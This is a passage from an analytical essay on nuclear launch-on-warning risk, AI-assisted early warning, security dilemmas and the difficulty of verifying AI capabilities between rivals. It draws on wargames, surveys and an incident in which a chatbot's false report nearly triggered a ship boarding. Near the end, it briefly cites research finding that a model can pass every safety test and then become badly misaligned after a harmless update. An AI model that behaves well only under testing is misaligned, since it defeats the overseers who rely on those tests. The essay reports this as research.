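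On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a computer error and told his superiors so. A mistaken launch requires both a false warning and people who accept it, so B can estimate the risk from how often false warnings occur and how often people accept them.

Suppose B receives f serious false warnings per year and accepts a fraction a of them as real. If the warnings arrive at random, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in T years is 1 − e^(−f × a × T). The values below are illustrative, since no one knows the true ones. With one false warning every two years and 1 per cent accepted, the chance over 20 years is about 9.5 per cent. If haste raises acceptance to 3 per cent, the chance rises to about 26 per cent.

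This risk is the r of the earlier hedging calculation, the added chance of disaster from the precaution itself. A false warning can't cause a launch in this way if B never fires on warning, so launching on warning adds the full 0.5 per cent a year at the lower rate of acceptance, or 1.5 per cent at the higher one. With the same small allowance for cost as before, the threat would have to exceed 0.6 or 1.6 per cent a year to justify it. In the earlier example, B's analysts put the threat at 0.4 per cent. Even if that is an annual figure, it is below both thresholds, and these are generous to launch on warning because they were calculated as if it would always prevent the loss, for instance by deterring A from attacking at all.

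Acceptance also depends on the political climate. If B accepts 1 per cent of false warnings in 19 calm years and 20 per cent in a single year of crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch over the 20 years rises from 9.5 per cent to about 18 per cent. Petrov's false alarm came during a tense year. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the Soviet Union had built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selective data that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed about American aggression. Its output contributed to a scare later that year, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

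### How better AI could prevent a mistaken launch

The opposing argument is that AI could remove many of the errors that make launch on warning dangerous. Analysts watching for an attack get tired, and satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can read. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways software might help. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that assesses whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behaviour before anyone mistakes a fault for an attack. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so this last use could matter a great deal.

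Better software could also make B less likely to miss a real attack. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to deliberate and feel less pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. B would lose this benefit if its officers trusted good software too little. Refusing all AI in a warning system could therefore be more dangerous than using some.

The argument is stronger on accuracy than on time. In the illustrative timetable, radar takes nine minutes to confirm a distant launch, mainly because the missiles have to rise above the horizon, which software can't speed up. Software could perhaps cut the assessment and briefing from three minutes to one, giving the leader 12 minutes instead of 10. To save much more, B would have to act on the satellite warning alone, trusting the software in place of a second sensor.

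Fewer false warnings help only if people don't become much readier to believe the ones that remain.

| Serious false warnings | Wrongly accepted | Chance of a mistaken launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One every 2 years | 1% | 9.5% |
| One every 2 years | 3% | 26% |
| One every 4 years | 1% | 4.9% |
| One every 4 years | 3% | 14% |
| One every 20 years | 3% | 3.0% |
| One every 20 years | 20% | 18% |

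If AI halves the number of false warnings, B is safer as long as the share it accepts as real less than doubles. If AI cuts them by nine-tenths, that share can rise almost tenfold before the gain disappears. Experiments give some reason to expect it to rise. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who found that people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it didn't mention, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were fully reliable.

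B's officers should stay sceptical even if their warning software is excellent. If the chance of a real attack is 0.4 per cent a year and the system gives one false warning every two years, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be real. If AI made false warnings ten times rarer, about one in fourteen would be real, so an officer who treated the improved system as nearly infallible would still be wrong about most warnings.

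States test missiles often, so software can learn what a launch looks like. But as Agahi points out, deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that the software may lack. AI warning is most likely to make B safer if B's engineers measure the false-alarm rate honestly, its officers practise handling wrong answers from the system, and its leaders use any extra minutes to think. If B instead fires sooner, or removes the officers who might object, the risk of war could rise even though its sensors are better.

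### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an AI error had passed through American checks that spring, during the war with Iran. Their account, summarised in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, rests on four unnamed sources. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command.

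Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced its contents and stopped the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats the claim that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but it is much less clear that it would have led to war.

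The case is relevant to decision speed because people were supervising at every stage, as Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and the first of them passed the error on. The later check worked because a cargo ship moves slowly enough for someone to reread the report, which B's officers would have no time to do in a 10-minute attack. The case doesn't show how often nuclear officers accept false alarms, since it involved no warning system or nuclear order.

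### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is the clearest current example of a state moving towards faster launch. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that China uses infrared satellites and several large radars to detect incoming missiles, so it can fire back before the first warhead explodes. Chinese writers call this an early-warning counterstrike. Richter and Tom examined Chinese military publications for signs of the safeguards that go with it.

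They looked above all for a rule like the American military's, which requires two different sources of information, normally a satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. The rule's value depends on the two sources failing independently. Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce ten false reports a year, each lasting ten minutes. If the faults are unrelated, false reports from both would overlap only about once in 260 years. But if both feed a single program that makes a serious mistake of its own once in ten years, B gets a false warning about that often.

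China has built both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks a firm two-source rule. Chinese military researchers, including some linked to a missile test site in Xinjiang, want to use machine learning to fuse data from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion can detect missiles faster and keep working if one sensor fails. But it can also obscure which sensor detected what, so an officer under pressure may accept a high-confidence combined result instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

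Other evidence also suggests a preference for speed. The 2020 edition of a leading Chinese military textbook calls for rapid response and for land-based missiles on high alert, and hardly mentions false alarms. In November 2025, China's National Defense University published praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command procedures. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time, the same optimistic case Agahi makes. Others are uneasy, including Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, who argued in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces.

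Richter and Tom think China probably doesn't have an automated retaliation system, and China's leader has publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. They also acknowledge that fusing data doesn't rule out a two-source rule, and that outsiders can't be very confident about such a secret subject. Their evidence is mostly engineering papers, and an engineer who designs a better detector has no reason to describe the rules for using it. They would change their view if they found that China uses fused results only as advice, runs separate programs for each type of sensor, or has leaders who openly discuss false alarms.

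China's practice of storing warheads apart from their launchers offers some protection against a nuclear launch on a false alarm, because the warheads would have to be fitted first. Silos that hold armed missiles don't have that protection. Fear of AI probably didn't start China's move toward faster launch, since a Chinese white paper called for better early warning and rapid response in 2015, long before the current worry about AI targeting.

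### Wargames about vulnerable command networks

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to test how people behave when a cyberattack might cut them off from their nuclear weapons. They ran it twelve times with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

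The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group received a cyber weapon that could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command network, another was told that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, a third got both treatments, and the last got neither. If vulnerability makes states strike first, the teams that were vulnerable but had no cyber weapon of their own should have been the most likely to do so.

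| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams with vulnerable networks were among the most cautious. No team wrote in its plan that it was using nuclear weapons out of fear for its own network, and many vulnerable players said they held back because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Teams with the cyber weapon took more risks. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had the weapon but not a vulnerable network used it, often as part of a wider attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

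Vulnerability had a different effect, which supports the worry about delegation. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by predelegating or automating it, though the paper gives no count. One team ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. The team planned to tell the neighbour about this order, under which malware alone could have started a nuclear war.

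The percentages are based on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent was about six. No opponent responded to the players' moves, and the cyber weapon was deliberately more powerful than any real one is likely to be. The game concerned cyberattacks in general, not AI. It is still useful evidence against the idea that a frightened state will simply fire first, and it suggests that fear is more likely to make B change who can launch.

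### Surveys about automated threats

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten others. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to two cars driving straight at each other, where a driver can win by throwing away the steering wheel. An automated launch system might work the same way, because an adversary can't persuade a computer not to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

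All the citizens and MPs read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, in which either Putin kept control of the decision or an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack. Each citizen saw one of these forms and each MP saw both. In the scenario, Western intelligence had confirmed the order, which made the threat more certain than it would usually be.

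In the first study, automation raised participants' average estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by about 12 percentage points, and of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The second study left out the first study's sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

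The MPs thought Russian nuclear use was about as likely when Putin kept control (38.5 per cent) as when the system was automated (39.1 per cent), but they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line in the automated case. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to explain backing down from one. In their 2026 article, they summarise the research as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the second effect was clear among the MPs.

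These results show a temptation to automate, but they don't show that any government would do so. They also concern a state using nuclear threats to support an invasion, whereas B wants automated retaliation because it fears attack. B could still reject it because of the risk of an accident, which is also why the public disliked it.

### Who can stand in for a leader?

Experiments with ordinary people can help show how elites would react. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which members of the public and elites reacted in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time, and to a similar degree almost 90 per cent. But other researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study were less impressed by Putin's explicit threats than the public was. A survey of the public alone would have overstated the credibility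 that automation adds.

The wargame players were more experienced than a typical survey sample. More than half had worked for at least 15 years, 27 per cent had government experience and 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise, while 18 per cent were students or early in their careers. Former officials know better than students how a cabinet works and what an alert involves, but none of the players had to live with the consequences of their decisions. Because 71 per cent were American, they may also be poor guides to how a Chinese or Pakistani leader would think.

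The studies are most useful for comparing conditions, such as whether vulnerable teams behave differently from safe ones. B can't use them to estimate how often a real leader would accept a false alarm. Neither study varied the time people had to decide, and the wargame teams had about three hours for both scenarios, so the illustrative rise in acceptance from 1 to 3 per cent under haste is not based on experimental measurement. A direct test would give experienced officers ambiguous warnings with either 3 or 12 minutes to respond, with or without AI advice.

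### Do confident states take fewer risks?

Horowitz argues that states confident in their retaliatory forces take fewer risks with AI, all else being equal. If this is right, B would become safer by improving its tunnels and decoys, even if A's software kept getting better, because B would feel less need to speed up.

Some evidence fits his claim. The United States has a very secure submarine force. In 2016, when it was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop". Russia, which relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. But Russia also has mobile missiles, submarines and thousands of warheads. The claim can't be tested if analysts explain every risky choice by inferring that the state felt insecure.

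The Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal when it built Perimeter, but it doubted whether anyone would be alive to give the order to launch. A fair test should therefore measure confidence in the weapons separately from confidence in command. It should also account for the type of government. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own officers and may prefer machines for that reason, even if their missiles are safe from attack.

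Researchers could test the claim by estimating each nuclear state's confidence from its submarine patrols, mobile forces and officials' statements before looking at its use of AI, then checking whether less confident states automate more of their warning and launch systems over the following years. Changes within a single country would be more convincing than differences between countries, because a country's type of government usually stays the same. If the claim is right and China's larger force makes its leaders more confident, they should become less willing to accept risky automation. If they instead automate more as their force becomes harder to destroy, that would be evidence against the claim.

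A wargame could provide a quicker answer. Researchers could tell some teams that 80 per cent of their weapons would survive an attack and others that only 10 per cent would, offer every team the same unreliable AI launch system, and compare how many in each group switched it on.

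## Judging how the rival will read the response

B's planners know that their extra trucks and faster launch procedures are precautions, but A's planners see only the trucks and the drills and have to work out what they are for. If A misjudges this, B's precautions may bring on the threat they were meant to guard against.

### How a spiral develops

A's planners didn't aim their image-analysis software at B, so when B responds with 100 more trucks, they see no reason for B to be frightened and conclude that it is probably preparing to threaten someone. A then orders more warheads and better satellites. B's planners already suspected that A was working towards a disarming strike, and A is now buying what such a strike would need. They order more trucks, and each government believes the other started the buildup.

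Jervis traces this process to a failure of empathy. Leaders who assume that everyone knows their arms are defensive will treat an objection as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it, which would make Soviet fear a sign of aggressive intent. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed and said that any country that felt threatened should remember the biblical warning that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

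To illustrate how much this mistake matters, suppose A's planners initially see a 20 per cent chance that B is expansionist, and think an expansionist B would build the trucks 90 per cent of the time. If they understand that a frightened B would also build them 60 per cent of the time, seeing the trucks should raise their estimate to 27 per cent. If they think a peaceful B would build them only 10 per cent of the time, seeing the trucks raises it to 69 per cent.

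A spiral can also die out. If A's first purchase costs 10 units and each side answers every increase with one half as large, the increases are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If each answer is four-fifths as large, the total is 50. If each answer is larger than the increase before it, spending grows until one side runs out of money or changes policy. Worst-case planning makes each answer larger relative to the increase that prompted it, because planners respond to what the rival might buy next as well as to what it has bought.

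### Attack, defence and telling them apart

If the security dilemma is so general, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" He answers that its severity depends largely on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may gain by striking first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure at once |
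| Offensive and defensive measures look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, though aggression may still succeed | Doubly stable |

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". No state can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, but an attacker can expect destruction in return, and Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for defence. On this view, weapons that can only retaliate against cities are defensive, while weapons that would protect a state's own cities by destroying the rival's missiles, on the ground or in flight, are offensive because they would free that state to attack.

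By this standard, defence still has the advantage in the contest over B's trucks. A needs about three W88 warheads for each truck B adds, and has to find the truck first, while B can hang up more netting cheaply. But governments act on what they believe about the balance. Before 1914 European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, and they raced to mobilise once war seemed likely, although the war soon became a stalemate in the trenches. If B's planners believe that A's software can find every truck, they too will behave as if attack had the advantage.

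Jervis also thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Warning governments about AI could create the same pressure. A warning may lead B to hide its trucks better, or it may convince B that waiting is too dangerous.

AI causes more trouble for the second condition. In 1978 Jervis could classify warning systems as purely defensive and the ability to locate missile submarines as offensive. Software that analyses intelligence can serve both purposes. Suppose A's program compares pictures of B's garrisons and detects that 30 trucks have left since yesterday. A needs that warning, because B might be preparing to fire. The same information gives A a place to start looking for the trucks.

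Warning still requires less than targeting. For warning, A only needs to know that many trucks have left, even if the count is off by a few and several hours old. For targeting, A needs each truck's position to within a few kilometres and a few minutes, and a fast link to a missile. B can't see the software, but it can count satellites and watch exercises. In the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga argued that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive even if nobody could draw an exact line. Image analysis alone is hard to classify, but it looks much more like preparation for an attack when combined with 60 radar satellites and missiles that A can redirect in flight.

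Even a peaceful state may be unable to give up a tool that could be used offensively. Jervis considered whether a state could show its good intentions by abandoning research into finding submarines, but he pointed out that it needs the research to know whether its own submarines are safe, and that it may have to hunt enemy submarines that attack shipping. Similarly, B's engineers built a truck detector to test their camouflage, but if A found out about it, A would see software for finding missile trucks.

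When nearly every state would buy a technology, buying it is weak evidence of a state's intentions. If a peaceful A would buy image analysis software 95 per cent of the time and an expansionist A 98 per cent, the purchase should raise B's estimate of the probability that A is expansionist only from 20 to 20.5 per cent. B shouldn't conclude from the purchase that A is hostile, though the software still makes B's trucks easier to find. If B learned that A had decided not to buy the software, its estimate should fall to about 9 per cent, but B has no reliable way to verify that A doesn't have it.

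On present evidence, AI that analyses intelligence belongs in the upper right of the table, where the dilemma is real but both sides can be fairly secure. It would move to the upper left if finding launchers became cheaper than hiding them.

### A game of restraint

A simple game shows how much two rivals must trust each other to show restraint. A and B each decide whether to arm, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are the value of each outcome to A, and B values its own outcomes the same way.

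| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Jervis compares this to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if everyone stays in place, but any one of them can chase a rabbit and leave the others with nothing.

Let p be the probability that B restrains itself. If A also restrains itself, its expected payoff is 4p. If A arms, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will restrain itself.

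In a nuclear rivalry, being caught unarmed could be worth far less than 0 to A. If it is worth −10, restraint has an expected value of 4p − 10(1 − p), and A needs p to be greater than 12/13, or about 92 per cent, to choose restraint. Nothing about B has changed, and A needs to be nearly certain only because it now has more to lose by being wrong.

Restraint makes sense for a country only if it believes the probability that its rival will also show restraint is greater than x/(x + y), where x is how much worse it is to face an armed rival without arms than with them, and y is how much better mutual restraint is than arming alone. If the value of mutual restraint rose from 4 to 6, perhaps because the two countries traded more, the thresholds would fall to 40 and 80 per cent. Reducing x also lowers the thresholds, which is why some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would be better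 off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened shelters.

A state that can survive a mistake can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to respond until an aggressor on the Continent revealed its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would already have been in serious danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. If A can improve its targeting without B noticing, B's position becomes more like Austria's.

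Each state must also consider what the other believes about it. B may be certain that A is peaceful but think there is a 10 per cent chance that A will arm because it fears B. B would then be only 90 per cent sure that A will not arm, so it would arm at the higher threshold.

The game is cruder than real policy, since governments can arm by degrees and change their minds. Planners can also leave out a possible outcome before they begin calculating. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither would build. With the 4 missing from the table, arming looks best whatever B does. An office whose only job is to protect B's trucks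 could easily omit the same outcome.

### The torpedo that looked like a doomsday machine

Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone Poseidon, revealed on television in 2015 as Status-6, shows how differently two sides can read the same weapon. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last resort that could steer itself past American defences after a first strike on Russia. Western observers saw something like the "cobalt bomb" in *Dr. Strangelove*, a device meant to spread long-lasting radioactive contamination.

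The project is now much closer to service. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that President Putin said in October 2025 that a test had launched the drone from a submarine and started its reactor. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry it, left its shipyard for sea trials on 17 August 2026, although Russia had scheduled it to enter service in 2020. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons, each 24 metres long with a range of 10,000 km. In July, Putin told sailors that the work was in its final stage, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that experts who spoke to the Russian newspaper Izvestia expect the first drones to go on duty before 2030.

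Poseidon's speed supports the Russian explanation. At its estimated top speed of 110 to 130 km/h, it would take more than three days to travel 10,000 km, far too slow for a disarming strike. By Jervis's standard, a slow weapon aimed at coastal cities is defensive, because Russia can't use it to protect itself by destroying American missiles.

An American planner could still have reason to worry. The Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon could wait in the ocean until it received a signal and could also attack groups of ships. A drone waiting 50 km from a naval base could reach it in less than half an hour and destroy submarines in port.

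The two readings are also closer than they appear. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon and says this is why people call it a doomsday weapon. Much of the alarm is about what sort of government would want one. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) explains that Russia's "strategic deterrence", which entered its military doctrine in 2010, covers continuous military and non-military pressure in peace as well as war. If frightening people in peacetime is part of deterrence, Western viewers may have understood the television slide much as Moscow wanted. This is an inference from doctrine, and no official has explained the slide that way.

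Not everyone abroad assumed the worst. *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026), from the Slovak news site Noviny.sk, reports that Western analysts think Russia is probably exaggerating what Poseidon can do. The case is good evidence that a retaliatory weapon can alarm a rival, but weaker evidence of a spiral, which would also require the rival to build something because of that alarm.

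### Tracking a small country's launchers

American work on tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles creates a harder problem, because Russia and China could believe the American explanation and still object. Their own launchers are better protected and more numerous, but the United States would learn a good deal about finding them by working on the easier targets.

The radar satellites that the United States plans to launch from 2028 will circle the whole Earth in low orbit, so any that watch North Korea will also pass over other countries. Designers could choose orbits that never reach far enough north to see most of Russia's missile bases. They couldn't avoid China this way, because it borders North Korea and lies at the same latitudes. China would have to judge the system by how many satellites it had, how often they passed over and which weapons received their data.

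A rival may object to a targeting capability even if it doesn't fear an attack. Geist and Lohn point out that a state could use the capability to extract concessions in a crisis without firing or even threatening to fire. China might be sure that no American president would risk a first strike and still worry about having to back down over Taiwan. The official American interest in damage limitation gives that worry some basis, so it isn't simply a misreading.

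The threat itself remains in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even an AI far more capable than people.

### What is new about an AI security dilemma?

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argues in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) that AI makes the security dilemma worse than earlier technologies did. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, gives three reasons. AI might advance so suddenly that states feel they must move first. Civilian technology can contain hidden military capabilities, so a rival may misread a peaceful commercial product. And private companies, which governments don't fully control, are driving much of the progress.

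Fear of a sudden breakthrough dates back at least to the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme to build one warned of almost certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got it first. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive falling behind for a while. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, argued much as the supporters had when it called defending against AI-equipped rivals without AI an invitation to disaster. The difference now is that software might improve existing satellites without a test or a construction site that would reveal the change.

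Railways were ambiguous long before AI, since they could carry grain or troops. Jervis observes that states used to be more alarmed by transport links that had no commercial value, because only a military purpose could explain them. Commercial value is a poor test for AI. A company can make money from software that counts lorries outside factories, and the same software might count missile trucks, so a profitable civilian use does little to reassure B. AI differs from railways here in degree, though the difference is large, and the same is true of satellites and cloud computing.

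Johnson's point about private companies is the most likely to be new, at least in nuclear rivalry. Arms manufacturers have long sold ships and guns to foreign governments. But Arms Control Today notes that companies increasingly own capabilities and data that affect deterrence, and cites Elon Musk changing how the Starlink satellite network operated, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat. Suppose B is 90 per cent sure that A's government will restrain itself, but sees a 30 per cent chance that A's companies will sell a tracking service anyway. If the two are independent, B can be only 63 per cent sure of not facing the capability, which is below the two-thirds it needs even in the milder game.

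This argument has limits too, because no company owns the warheads needed to destroy B's trucks, and governments can regulate what their satellite companies sell. Companies can make it harder for A to promise that nobody will find the trucks, but only A's government can decide to attack them.

### When the rival wants more than security

An expansionist state might value arming alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 4. Arming is then its best choice whatever the other side does, so reassurance will not change its decision.

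B may not know whether A is peaceful or expansionist. Suppose B thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A is expansionist, and an 85 per cent chance that a peaceful A would restrain itself. B is then only 64 per cent sure that A will restrain itself and should arm, even though A is probably peaceful. If the payoff for being caught unarmed is −10, a chance of about 8 per cent that A is expansionist is enough to make B arm.

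Knowing about the security dilemma can lead to the opposite mistake. Jervis argues that British leaders were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. By January 1939 Neville Chamberlain had become more suspicious. When Mussolini told him that German rearmament was defensive, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, and asked why it wanted more arms.

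His question is a good test, but states that are only frightened often fail it, because their rivals underestimate how threatening they themselves look. Defensive measures can also help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France couldn't come to their aid. Similarly, a Russia that trusts Poseidon to deter an American attack might feel freer to threaten its neighbours.

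The best reply to this objection is that B doesn't always have to decide what A wants. Tunnels and netting protect B's trucks whether A is greedy or afraid, and do little to help B attack. B does have to decide when it considers measures that would threaten A, such as a faster launch or more accurate missiles.

### Can the outcome prove a spiral?

Two rivals with growing arsenals may be caught in a spiral, or one may be expansionist, or each may be building for domestic reasons. The weapons look the same in all three cases. Even the Cold War is a disputed example. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls asking Jervis when they met, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" He had been stunned to realise that Jervis, of all people, had argued that the security dilemma didn't cause the Cold War.

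To show that a spiral is happening, researchers need evidence of motive, such as private records in which planners say they made a purchase because they feared the rival. They could also look at what happens when one side makes a concession. According to Jervis, an insecure state will reduce its arms if its rival is conciliatory and respond in kind if its rival confronts it. An expansionist state is more likely to take the concession and keep building.

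No such evidence yet shows that AI has caused a nuclear spiral, and the causes of China's expansion remain in dispute. The argument about AI is therefore a prediction based on incentives. The lack of evidence doesn't make it wrong, because the relevant records would be secret for decades even if it were right.

### Correcting a misreading

States sometimes realise they have misjudged a rival. In the 1950s, American military officers disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. By the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of officers thought its motives were mainly defensive. Jervis attributes the détente of those years partly to American leaders accepting that the Soviet Union might be afraid of them.

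That change took nearly twenty years, and both sides bought many missiles in the meantime. A mistake about AI may be harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same system and each expect to win a war. Tests might not settle the disagreement, because a rival can doubt that they show what the system would do in wartime.

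Disbelief can also calm a rivalry. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

### More than two players

During the Cold War, five of the six nuclear-armed states regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. Geist and Lohn contrast this with the present, when China worries about the United States, Russia and India, and India worries about China and Pakistan. An American satellite system meant to watch North Korea might lead China to add launchers, India to respond to China, and Pakistan to arm in response to India.

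Trust also becomes harder to sustain with a second rival. If B is safe only when both rivals show restraint, and it is 80 per cent sure of each independently, it is only 64 per cent sure of both. To meet the higher threshold, it would have to be about 96 per cent sure of each. Johnson adds the danger of a "catalytic" war, in which a state without nuclear weapons, or a private group, uses AI to provoke a war between nuclear states, so B could no longer assume that a false message in its network came from A.

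Three states can't each be as strong as the other two combined. If A is at least as strong as B and C together, and B is at least as strong as A and C together, then C must have no strength at all. But to deter a nuclear attack, a state needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate, even if it can't match its rivals, and in principle all three states can have that at once.

But B's planners may still prepare for a joint attack. If A fired the 400 warheads it can spare, about 167 of B's 300 trucks would survive. If C could spare 400 as well, only about 33 would survive, just above the 30 that B wants. A's planners, thinking only of their own 400 warheads, would expect more than five times as many survivors as B wants and might well ask, as Chamberlain did, what the rest are for.

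## Why machine learning makes reassurance harder

A's government may realise that B is building trucks out of fear and decide to reassure B. It could say, truthfully, that it bought its image software to watch a small third country and that the software would miss most of B's trucks. B's planners would still have no reason to give up their worst case of 90 per cent, because a government preparing an attack would say the same. They would want evidence of what the software can do, what A uses it for and how quickly either could change.

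What the software can do depends on the satellites that supply its images as well as on the trained model. Suppose the model spots a truck in 90 per cent of the satellite images that show one, and A's missiles need a position less than 10 minutes old. If a satellite photographs each truck every two hours, A has a usable position for only 7 or 8 trucks in 100 at any moment. With a photograph every 10 minutes, it has one for about 90. The model is the same in both cases, so B would learn little from it without also knowing the satellites' schedule.

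A would find it even harder to show what it uses the model for. Its officers could run the model over the third country's roads in the morning and B's forests in the afternoon, and neither the satellites nor the data centre would look any different from outside. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that civilian demand drives most AI work and that this work takes place indoors, where satellites can't see it.

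Any answer can also go out of date quickly. A needs years to double its missile force, but its engineers can copy a model to another site in the time it takes to send a large file, and can install a retrained version overnight. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a workshop series on trustworthy language models, describes research by Bakman and colleagues, who found that a model can pass every safety test and then become badly misaligned, or at odds with its developers' aims, after a single harmless training update. Their finding concerns the behaviour of language models, not skill at finding trucks, but it is a good reason not to rely on a test of last month's version.

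Retraining gives A no extra satellites or warheads, so B's calculation that 400 spare W88s could cover only about 133 trucks still holds. But retraining might raise the number of trucks A could find from 10 to 133 without any change B could observe.

### Weapons that satellites could count

The main Cold War agreements limited weapons that were large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Satellites could watch a state dig silos, build submarines and test missiles. Even before satellites existed, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleships without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that this worked because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The governments that signed these treaties failed to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory that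 made airliners could soon switch to bombers.

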